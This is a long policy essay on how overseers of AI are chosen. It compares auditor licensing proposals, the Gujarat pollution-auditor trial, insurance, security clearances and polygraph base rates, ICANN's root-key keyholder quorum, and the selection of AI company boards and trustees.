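At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would require some AI developers to hire a licensed auditor. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. A new Under Secretary would license and oversee IVOs, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Department of Commerce would set minimum technical qualifications and independence rules, according to *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an article supporting the bill from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the previous three years, and they could choose which licensed IVO to hire.

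Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, praises the federal bill because it would let the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves inadequate. Fathom has promoted the IVO model for years, so its approval is unsurprising. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the bill was still before committees of the House of Representatives in September. If it passed, states could no longer adopt new laws on third-party audits of frontier developers, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. California might then be unable to add the duty that its two laws lack.

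On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, has no legal force, and sets no qualifications for the auditor.

| | Who decides who is qualified | Who picks the auditor for a company | Must the company have one? | Status |
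|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | Mostly the auditor itself | The company | No | Law; register due by January 2029 |
| California, SB 813 | A state agency | The company | No | Law; criteria due by January 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | A state department | The company, from at most five | No | Law; starts July 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No licensing body | The company | Yes, every year | Passed by July 2026, then awaiting signature |
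| FRONTIER Act | The Department of Commerce | The company, from those licensed | Yes, if very large | Before House committees in September 2026 |
| White House accord | Nobody specified | The company | Only by voluntary promise | Signed September 2026 |

Governments differ considerably over who may audit, but in all these schemes the company picks its own auditor from those who qualify, as the third column shows.

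AI companies have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works inside a company can see far more than an auditor who visits once a year, but may come to depend on the company's goodwill for access. The pledges are voluntary, so the companies can withdraw them. As of early October 2026, no law specified who could serve as such an evaluator or protected one whom the company wanted to remove.

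### Why it matters who pays

AI Frontiers objects that developers under such schemes would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives certifiers an incentive to be lenient. California's ban on fees that depend on the result only partly meets this objection, because a client unhappy with the result can still hire someone else the next year.

An auditor could have a strong financial incentive to hide a serious fault. Suppose she expects to earn $4 million from a client over the next few years and discovers such a fault. If reporting it raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, reporting costs her $1.2 million on average. If she keeps quiet and someone finds out, she loses her registration and business worth $15 million. She therefore expects to make more money by keeping quiet unless the chance of discovery is above 8%, since 8% of $15 million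 is $1.2 million.

The state could change the auditor's incentives in two ways without relying on her character. It could repeat some audits to raise the chance of discovery. Or it could stop the client from choosing her, so that her report has no effect on her future income. She would then lose nothing by being honest, and even a 1% chance of discovery would make silence the worse choice.

### The Gujarat trial

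Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested both changes together in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups for two years. One group kept the usual system. For the other, they changed four things:

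1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
3. Independent teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the usual system tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because the owners could no longer count on a favorable report.

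This is good evidence for the objection. The auditors in both groups had the necessary equipment and training, so the false readings came mainly from their incentives, and a stricter entrance exam would not have prevented them.

But the trial doesn't show which change produced the effect. A regulator that copied only the random assignment, without the repeated measurements, might see a much smaller effect. Going by the sums above, the two could reinforce each other, because random assignment removes the reward for lying and repeated measurements add a penalty for it.

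A chimney is also easier to check than an AI system. A second team can measure the same smoke with the same kind of instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether a model's risk of helping with a cyberattack is acceptable, and a regulator who saw only their reports could not tell honest disagreement from favouritism. The method would transfer best to narrow questions with repeatable tests, such as how often a model complies with a fixed set of dangerous requests.

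Gujarat's usual audit system may have been more corrupt than most, and AI auditors who care about their scientific reputation might behave better than factory auditors even if the client pays them. But the state would then be relying on the auditors' integrity, which California's register does not measure.

### Random assignment and a common pool

No American proposal described here assigns auditors at random, but Anthropic has supported part of the idea. In a policy framework published in June 2026 and quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it suggested government money or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. Anthropic would be among the companies evaluated, so the suggestion is more credible than a request to pay its own evaluator would have been. But pooled funding helps less if the developer still chooses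 who receives the money.

A lottery would be harder to run for advanced AI than for factories because there are so few companies. If four developers each drew one of five licensed IVOs at random, with repeats allowed, any given IVO would have a 41% chance (0.8 to the fourth power) of getting no client. It might then close, or make up the lost income by selling advice to developers it could have to audit the following year. The pool would therefore have to pay IVOs for being available as well as for finished audits.

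The lottery should also include only auditors who are competent in the subject, since an IVO that specialises in cybersecurity may be useless for judging biological risks. A regulator could hold a separate draw for each subject, but with only two or three candidates per draw, the developer would have a good chance of guessing the result. Even so, a draw between two competent auditors would stop the developer from dismissing one of them for an unwelcome report.

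Developers might object to letting an auditor they didn't choose see their most valuable secrets. Anthropic's framework would bind evaluators to confidentiality but otherwise leave them largely free to publish their concerns. A licence could impose the same duty of confidentiality on every auditor in the draw.

### Public auditors

Governments could also employ auditors directly. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, including those for nuclear safety and medicines, to work out which AI audits public bodies should conduct. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical audits that require access to a model's inner workings. These audits involve sensitive information, and the developer's claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public supervision could handle audits of a company's governance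 and security, and tests that only need a model's outputs.

A public auditor doesn't lose income when she annoys a developer. But she may still want a job with one, so a government would need its own rule on moving between public auditing and the industry. It would also have to find enough competent people, and Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of staff. According to AI Frontiers, supporters of IVOs doubt that public auditing would work because they think agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it.

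That argument concerns competence, while the Gujarat trial concerns incentives. Stein and colleagues propose a division of labour that accounts for both, assigning scarce public experts to the audits where a false clean report would do the most harm. The proposal rests on analogies with other industries, though, and nobody has compared public and private AI auditors on the same systems. A government could run such a comparison on a small scale by having both examine a model with planted faults.

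### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers prefers to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk must pay when things go wrong, whereas a lenient auditor may only lose some reputation, so the insurer would have reason to inspect the developer carefully or hire an auditor who does. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, adds a comparison with fire insurance. Making a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours. The homeowner has no financial reason to consider that benefit, but a company that insures most of the street does.

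An insurer can reward safety only if it can see it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers of businesses that use AI often can't tell which models a customer runs, how it governs them, or whether its safeguards exist. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still didn't develop a way to verify customers' precautions. Insurers of a few large developers could demand much better access, but letting insurers pick the auditors wouldn't make it any easier to find auditors who understand what they see.

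An insurer also has no financial reason to care about losses beyond what it must pay. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage and the policy covers $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million, so a $2 million inspection isn't worth it to the insurer even if it would remove the risk entirely. A higher compulsory limit would help, but only up to the most that any insurer could afford to pay. For larger disasters, insurance is the wrong way to choose an overseer, and a public or randomly assigned auditor would have a better reason to inspect the model.

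## Security clearances and the keyholders of the internet's root zone

An auditor who wants to please her clients will probably slant many reports, so a regulator that repeats some of her work has a good chance of noticing. Such checks may miss a spy, who could behave perfectly for years and then copy an AI model in an afternoon. This matters for choosing overseers because some need dangerous access to do their job. For example, someone who tests whether an unreleased model can help build a weapon may see information that a foreign government wants.

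The US government investigates people before giving them access to secrets. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, also runs background checks on the people who help guard its most important key, but its main safeguard is that none of them can act alone.

### How an American clearance works

A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information. The criteria are in the Security Executive Agent's *SEAD 4*, which has applied across the executive branch since June 2017. Officials called adjudicators weigh all the reliable information about an applicant, good and bad, and decide whether she is an acceptable risk. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) calls this the whole-person concept. According to Jones's guide for job seekers, *The Whole-Person Concept*, a bankruptcy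 or an old drug charge may count against an applicant, but she can answer it with evidence in her favour and appeal if she is denied a clearance.

The criteria are public, but it is hard to verify that adjudicators have applied them well. The investigation is confidential, and two careful adjudicators could disagree about whether ten years of steady employment outweigh a gambling debt.

The government also keeps checking people after it has cleared them, under a separate directive on continuous evaluation listed in the official *Trusted Workforce Policy Index*. This is sensible because a first interview can't reveal that a foreign service will recruit someone ten years later. Other directives cover the use of polygraphs (lie detectors) and public social media posts, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Policy Guidance*.

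None of this measures competence. An AI company might learn from an evaluator's clearance that she is unlikely to sell its secrets, but not whether she can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Screening for spies is difficult mainly because there are so few of them. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US National Research Council, shows this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, ten of whom are spies. Everyone takes a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reviewers thought real polygraph screening could not be that accurate.

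The employer has to decide how suspicious a result must be before someone fails. The review works out the results of a low threshold, which catches most of the spies, and a high one, which lets most of the loyal employees pass.

| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies caught | 8 | 2 |
| Spies missed | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees wrongly flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of flagged people who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

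With the suspicious threshold, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who does. With the friendly threshold, the test is right about more than 99.5% of the workforce, but it misses most of the people it was supposed to find. (A test that passed everybody would be right about 99.9%.)

The share in the last row comes from Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the proportion of spies in the workforce, *c* the proportion of spies who fail the test and *f* the proportion of loyal employees who fail it, the share of flagged people who are spies is

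*bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here *b* is 0.001, *c* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, which gives 0.5%. If half the people tested were guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal investigation, it would be 83%. So a test that is fairly informative about a suspect can be almost useless for screening staff. The National Research Council found that the proportion of guilty people among those tested, called the base rate, matters far more than the test's accuracy or the choice of threshold. It also stressed that the problem affects any test of similar accuracy, so replacing the polygraph with an interview or a questionnaire wouldn't solve it.

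If the test's false-alarm rate were 0.08% instead of 16%, it would still wrongly flag eight loyal employees while catching eight spies, so half the people it flagged would be innocent.

A second check helps less than one might expect. If a background investigation had the same error rates as the polygraph and its mistakes were independent, investigating only the 1,606 people who failed the polygraph would flag about six spies and 256 loyal employees. The mistakes may not be independent, since a spy trained to beat one check may also be trained to beat the other. The reviewers saw good theoretical reasons to combine checks but found no serious studies of doing so in security screening.

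Screening works much better for common faults. If 200 of 1,000 candidates for an oversight job were incompetent, a test with the same error rates would catch 160 of them and wrongly reject 128 good candidates. That is a large loss, but most of the people rejected would be incompetent. A competence test can therefore be worth using even if its accuracy would be too low for finding spies.

The reviewers saw some value in polygraph screening, which may deter spies and prompt confessions if people believe it works. But the same belief can make an employer careless about its other precautions. The reviewers recommended that employers who use the test treat a failure as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for dismissal.

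The US Department of Energy, whose screening programme the review examined, later began using polygraphs mostly when it had a specific reason to test someone. It estimated that this reduced the number of employees subject to a polygraph from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. If the reasons are good ones, a larger share of the people tested will be real security risks, so a failed test is stronger evidence.

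### Vetting the staff of AI companies

In June 2026, the US government took two very different approaches to AI company staff within a week. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) instructed defence, energy and intelligence officials to set up partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. The government's help may include "assisting with personnel vetting".

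On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which describes the episode, argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct instead of shutting out foreigners. It cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Screening for a foreign background would therefore flag most of them, which is of little use for finding a handful of spies.

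The article proposes checks that depend on what an employee can reach:

- Most staff would need only a check of their status and a search of official lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or test them for cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear risks, would also face questions about travel, contacts and business ties in certain countries.
- The few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or switch off its safeguards would go through something close to a clearance, based on SEAD 4, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

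Testing only people in sensitive jobs would put fewer innocent people under suspicion. Suppose that 200 of a company's 5,000 employees could copy the weights. A test that wrongly flags 16% of loyal people would flag about 32 of them, compared with about 800 if everyone took it. But a flag would be no more reliable unless spies are more common in the sensitive jobs, which they may well be, since spies have good reason to apply for them.

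Nobody knows what fraction of AI company employees are spies. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. In Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a security consultant said, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." He sells threat assessments, so he has an interest in a high number. Even by his estimate, a company of 7,000 would have seven spies, or one in 1,000, the same rate as in the polygraph example.

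The engineer pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer pointed out that the charge was illegal recording, not stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, the engineer had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for an AI venture. A review of foreign contacts might have identified this if he had disclosed it, but it would also have flagged many colleagues who merely keep in touch with people in their home countries.

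Former employees complained instead that anyone who could access OpenAI's code could also see the technical details of many projects. If so, restricting that access might achieve more than better vetting, because it limits what an undetected spy can take. OpenAI told NDTV that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

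AI companies have also been training staff and hiring specialists. OpenAI employees have had to consider how to respond to a friendly stranger at a playground who keeps asking about their work. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA, and counter-intelligence jobs at leading AI companies are recent, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. These measures seem less prone to the base-rate problem than screening, because warning employees about strangers doesn't involve accusing anyone. However, they do little to stop an employee who already intends to steal.

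There is political pressure for more scrutiny. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Humans First, an advocacy group, has warned about foreign nationals' access to sensitive information at AI companies. The government may also restrict access without vetting anyone. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that a federal framework for reviewing new models would limit employees' access to their own company's model during a review of up to 30 days.

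Clearances could also determine who may oversee AI. In November 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews of powerful models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that his bill would have the National Security Agency examine such models before release. He is probably right that some tests require secret information about weapons. But if all serious tests required a clearance, the government would in effect choose who could run them.

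### Clearances and critics

People often complain that officials can use clearances against critics. Suppose an evaluator tells Congress that a model used by the military is unsafe. An official who resents this could reopen her file and find a foreign cousin or an unpaid loan. Clearance decisions rest on a judgement of the whole person, so he could give a legitimate reason for withdrawing hers. She would struggle to prove that it wasn't his real reason, because much of the file is confidential.

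NSPM-11 gives AI companies some reason to worry about this, because it directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as covering companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. The provision doesn't concern individual clearances, but a company that accepted help with vetting could end up taking advice on which employees to trust from a customer it is in dispute with. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* makes the broader criticism that decisions about who may use advanced models are moving out of open politics and into national security.

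Published criteria and a right of appeal offer some protection, since an official must at least connect his decision to a known rule. A provision of American export law on military technology adds another safeguard. Under it, nationality alone does not bar someone from access, and the focus is on factors such as regular travel and continuing contacts.

California law protects job applicants more directly. An employer that buys an investigative report on a candidate must tell her about the inquiry, get her written permission and let her request a copy. An expert on economic espionage told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they shouldn't show a counter-intelligence assessment to its subject. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation,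 or that Congress could override the state rules for certain AI jobs.

The espionage expert has a point, since a real spy could learn from the report what the investigators had missed. But under the first suggestion, an honest evaluator might lose her access because of a recommendation that neither she nor her employer could examine. It might be better to let a reviewer with a clearance read the whole file and have the power to overturn the recommendation. The reviewer should work for neither the company nor the agency that made the recommendation. The evaluator should at least learn which published criterion she failed.

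### The keyholders of the root zone

ICANN's method is designed on the assumption that vetting will sometimes fail. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses that computers use. Someone who could forge these translations could send a bank's customers to a fake website. A security system called DNSSEC prevents this with digital signatures that computers can check against keys further up the hierarchy. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that a single key at the top signs the keys that sign the root zone.

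ICANN keeps this key in secure hardware at two sites in the United States and uses it at four ceremonies a year. It recruits outsiders, called trusted community representatives, to take part. Fourteen of them are crypto officers, who attend the ceremonies. Another seven hold smart cards that would decrypt a backup of the key after a disaster. An ordinary ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, prepares a file of the keys to be signed.
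2. Crypto officers use their own physical keys to open safe deposit boxes containing smart cards.
3. Three of a group of seven officers activate the hardware.
4. The hardware signs the keys while the officers and outside auditors watch.
5. The officers attest that everyone followed the procedure.

Verisign's 2023 CircleID article, *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, gives transparency as one of the two main reasons for holding the ceremonies. The scripts, logs and photographs are online, according to *DNSSEC Information* from IANA, the part of ICANN's organisation that manages the root key. An outsider can therefore check much of what the officers did. This matters more for an overseer who follows a fixed script than for one who must use her judgement.

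### How ICANN chooses them

ICANN first invited volunteers in April 2010. The call was open for less than two weeks and attracted 61 candidates, according to IANA's *A provisional approach to DNSSEC Root Key Management* (2010). Forty of them came from the regions served by the North American and European registries and only four from the African registry's region, which limited how evenly ICANN could spread the 21 places.

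One successful candidate described the vetting in a presentation by JPRS (2010), the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. He had to sign a declaration that he had not been involved in crime for 15 years and was not on trial. ICANN asked his referees how long they had known him and how suitable he was on a scale of one to ten. This is much less thorough than a security clearance investigation, and referees are unlikely to give a low score to a candidate who picked them.

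ICANN made the final choice, as its chief operating officer had announced from the start in *Trusted Community Representatives* (2010). Today volunteers can apply at any time, and IANA's staff review the applications whenever a place falls vacant. Under IANA's current *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, candidates must have integrity, objectivity and sound judgement, understand the domain name system, speak English and serve without pay, though they can claim travel costs and a stipend. As a group they should be as geographically and culturally diverse as the other criteria allow. Nobody from ICANN, Verisign or PTI, the ICANN affiliate that performs IANA's work, may serve.

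These criteria are public, but outsiders can easily check only some of them, such as where a keyholder works. It is hard to check others, such as whether she has an open mind. IANA publishes the names and countries of the people it selects, but keeps its discussions of candidates confidential. In 2010 ICANN had planned to publish all the candidates' names, which would have let critics see whom it had not selected.

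IANA can also remove a crypto officer who fails to attend at least one ceremony a year, and it may retire any officer after five years. It replaces at most one long-serving officer per regular ceremony, starting with whoever has served longest. If officers have served equally long, it replaces the one who has attended the fewest ceremonies, and if they are still tied, the one who has been absent longest. This fixed order makes it harder to single out an officer who has asked awkward questions, although IANA still controls the timetable.

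ICANN chooses the keyholders who watch it use the key, and it can remove them, so they aren't entirely independent of it. This is less worrying than a company choosing its own auditor, because the keyholders' job is narrow and outsiders can examine the records. But the years of successful ceremonies are weak evidence that ICANN picks honest people, because the keyholders may never have had to stop anyone at ICANN from misusing the key.

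### Three out of seven

According to IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy*, three of seven crypto officers must take part to activate the hardware. A minimum number like this is called a quorum. Suppose that each officer has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The figure is invented, and for people with good reputations it is probably too high. The chance that exactly *k* of the seven are corrupt is

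C(7, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(7 − *k*),

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of seven. This gives 69.8% for none, 25.7% for one and 4.1% for two. Together these make up about 99.6%, so the chance that at least three are corrupt is only about 0.4%.

A larger quorum would protect better against corruption but make it harder to hold a ceremony. The table adds a second invented figure, a 20% chance that any one officer can't attend.

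| Officers needed | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that too few can come |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 15% |

With these figures, three is the only number that keeps both risks at or below about 0.5%. ICANN also has other safeguards, so three corrupt officers could not use the key by themselves.

Even mediocre vetting still helps. If better background checks halved each officer's chance of being corrupt to 2.5%, the chance of three corrupt officers would fall to about 0.05%, less than a seventh of what it was. The same improvement would only halve the risk for an employer that relies on a single cleared person.

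### When the keyholders have something in common

The calculation assumes that each officer is corrupt or honest independently of the others. The AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match relies on a similar assumption. Suppose three of the seven officers work for the same company, and there is a 5% chance that the company orders all three to misuse the key and they obey. Each officer still has a 5% chance of being corrupt, so vetting them one at a time would show nothing unusual. But the chance of a corrupt quorum rises to about 5%, around 13 times as high as before.

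IANA deals with this case by requiring the officers to come from "organizationally separate parties". Geographic diversity helps in a similar way, since a government that can threaten three of its own residents may be unable to threaten people in other countries. The rule excluding ICANN's and Verisign's staff resembles California's conflict rules for auditors, but it also keeps the two organisations that handle the root zone from filling the quorum with people who answer to them.

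A shared selector is harder to avoid. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the selectors have a serious blind spot, such as trusting anybody whom a certain well-liked engineer recommends. Each officer's chance of being corrupt is 32% if they have it and 2% if they don't. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least three corrupt officers rises to about 4%, roughly ten times the original figure. This can happen without anyone bribing the selectors, because they only have to make the same mistake several times.

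ICANN chooses all the crypto officers, so its rules don't remove this risk. It could let several organisations fill the seats separately, for example by giving each of the five regional internet registries one or two. The registries might choose less carefully than ICANN, but they would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

AI companies could require a quorum for rare, well-defined actions, such as copying a model's weights or switching off its safeguards. But RAND points out that insights into how to build better models are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through conversation. A quorum cannot prevent leaks of that kind, so companies would still need to vet employees and limit who knows what.

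The people in the quorum would also need to be independent of whoever might misuse the model. If a company required three of its engineers to approve any copying of the weights, a lone spy would have to recruit two colleagues. But the same three engineers would be a weaker check on a chief executive who wanted to switch off a safeguard to win a contract, because they would all work for him.

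## Trustees and boards chosen by the companies they oversee

A company that wants a real check on its chief executive needs people who don't work for the chief executive. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all set up bodies to bring in more independent judgement, but each time somebody at the company or on its board had to pick the first members.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, list five choices a company makes when setting up such a board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. Companies that create the board committee promised in the White House accord will face the same choices. The choice of members matters less if the other four leave the board weak, because even a harsh critic poses little risk to the company on a board that can't decide anything.

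### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019, Google's Kent Walker announced a council to complement the company's internal ethics procedures (*An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, 2019). Google had invited eight people, including economists, philosophers, policymakers and technologists. They would meet four times a year and write reports on Google's AI projects, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*. It isn't clear how Google chose them.

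Google employees demanded the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In an open letter, they called her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", as Fortune (2019) reported. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates signed the petition against her, according to Common Dreams (2019). Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, whose company develops autonomous systems for the defence industry. Thousands of employees had already protested against Google's work on drone imaging for the US Air Force.

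Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, turned down his seat within days. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, which had never met, according to AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019). Google said the council couldn't work as intended "in the current environment".

The complaint about Gibbens concerned a possible conflict of interest. Google could have settled that in advance with a published rule, such as one excluding anyone who sells AI to armed forces. A rule about members' values is harder to write. A council on the ethics of AI presumably needs members who disagree about ethics, and a company that excludes conservatives also takes a side. But employees who thought James was hostile to trans people had little reason to expect her to protect them from a biased algorithm.

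Outsiders could look up James's and Gibbens's employers because Google had published the members' names. They couldn't tell whether the eight members would be good at the job, and Google never found out. Google's staff had no power to remove James, but they embarrassed the company, and it closed the whole council. Google would have found it harder to close a council that had its own legal identity and money.

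### How Meta's Oversight Board renews itself

Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against moderation decisions, many of which automated systems now make. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta must respond to the board's broader recommendations but can reject them, according to Quartz (2026).

Meta chose the Board's first co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other members. The public can nominate candidates but can't vote on them. The Board has since taken over some of the selection. When it needed a new co-chair in 2026, its members selected Khaled Mansour, a member since 2022, and its trustees appointed him. In *Oversight Board Leadership Update*, his fellow co-chairs, Carozza and San Martín, praised his leadership on the Board and his three decades of work on human rights, conflict and journalism. They didn't say who else the members had considered or how the vote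 went, so outsiders can confirm Mansour's career but can't tell whether he was the best candidate.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board can serve up to three three-year terms, but no more than two as co-chair. Helle Thorning-Schmidt and Michael McConnell, two of the original co-chairs, reached the co-chair limit in 2026 and stepped down. They are staying on as ordinary members for a third term, so some of Meta's original choices may still be on the Board in 2029.

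Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already handed over. In May 2026, Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had secured the Board's operations through 2028. The new funding was $13 million, according to Heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*.

However, the trust protects only the money already in it. Unnamed sources in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* said that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. They also said Meta was referring fewer cases. The Board has tried to find work with AI companies, but this would require changing its legal documents, and Quartz reports that Meta hasn't moved forward with the idea.

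Platformer's sources attributed the cuts to shifting priorities and budget pressure, so they may not be punishment for any ruling. But Board members who worry about their staff's jobs know that the company they oversee pays for those jobs. Fixed terms protect members' seats but don't guarantee the Board's funding.

### Does the Board stand up to Meta?

Board members have continued to criticise the company in public. In September 2026 they ruled against Meta over two AI-made videos. One attributed invented remarks about refugees to a Scottish politician, and the other ridiculed a Muslim activist who had spoken about menstrual health. The Board found Meta's rules inadequate to deal with the rapid spread of such fakes, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026), a Hungarian report. After the ruling, Meta said it would take down the video of the politician.

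In October the Board accused Meta of "recurrent enforcement failures" during the American midterm campaign and Brazil's presidential election, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). Meta had deactivated the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, on a weekend of nationwide demonstrations. It apologised and blamed an automated system. The Board said the account should have been in cross-check, a Meta programme that would probably have prevented the error, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026).

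This is decent evidence of independence, because the Board spoke up in the week when Brazil's top electoral court was demanding proof that Meta treated both candidates equally, and Meta had an obvious interest in the Board's silence. Meta implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the Board made between 2020 and 2025, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That figure is less informative, because a board can raise it by recommending things the company already wants to do.

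Even a Board with good members can miss errors or respond too late. In the activist's case, Meta's systems had automatically closed both the original complaint and the appeal. The more complaints end this way, the more the Board depends on a few persistent people to learn about the software's errors. As a second-degree overseer, the Board could criticise the suspension of the No Kings account only after the protests.

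### How Anthropic's trustees choose their successors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees and holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The directors choose and supervise the chief executive. The trust doesn't review individual AI outputs.

Anthropic's board selected the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. The company wanted thoughtful people with strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks, benefits and likely development, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees must have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms, and current trustees elect new ones.

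Trustees must still consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, and they do not describe the company as having a veto.

By 21 October 2026, only one of the Anthropic trust's five original trustees remained, and one seat was vacant, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*.

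| Trustee | Background | Reason given for the appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | The general qualities sought in the first five |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Experience of national security |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Judgement about AI's effects on workers and economies |
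| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist and former dean of science | Commitment to data, evidence and scientific integrity |

The reasons are more specific than the published criteria and mostly easier to check. An outsider can confirm that Bernanke knows about economic crises, for example, but can't verify "strong character". Anthropic hasn't announced any test of how well a candidate understands AI. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, but none of the four in the table is mainly known for AI safety research. The commentator thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks suited to good corporate governance rather than to AI safety.

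Trustees choose directors and don't test models, so a lack of expertise in AI may matter less than it seems. A physicist or a central banker could be a good judge of people. But a trustee needs to know enough about AI to notice when a candidate for the board doesn't take the risks seriously.

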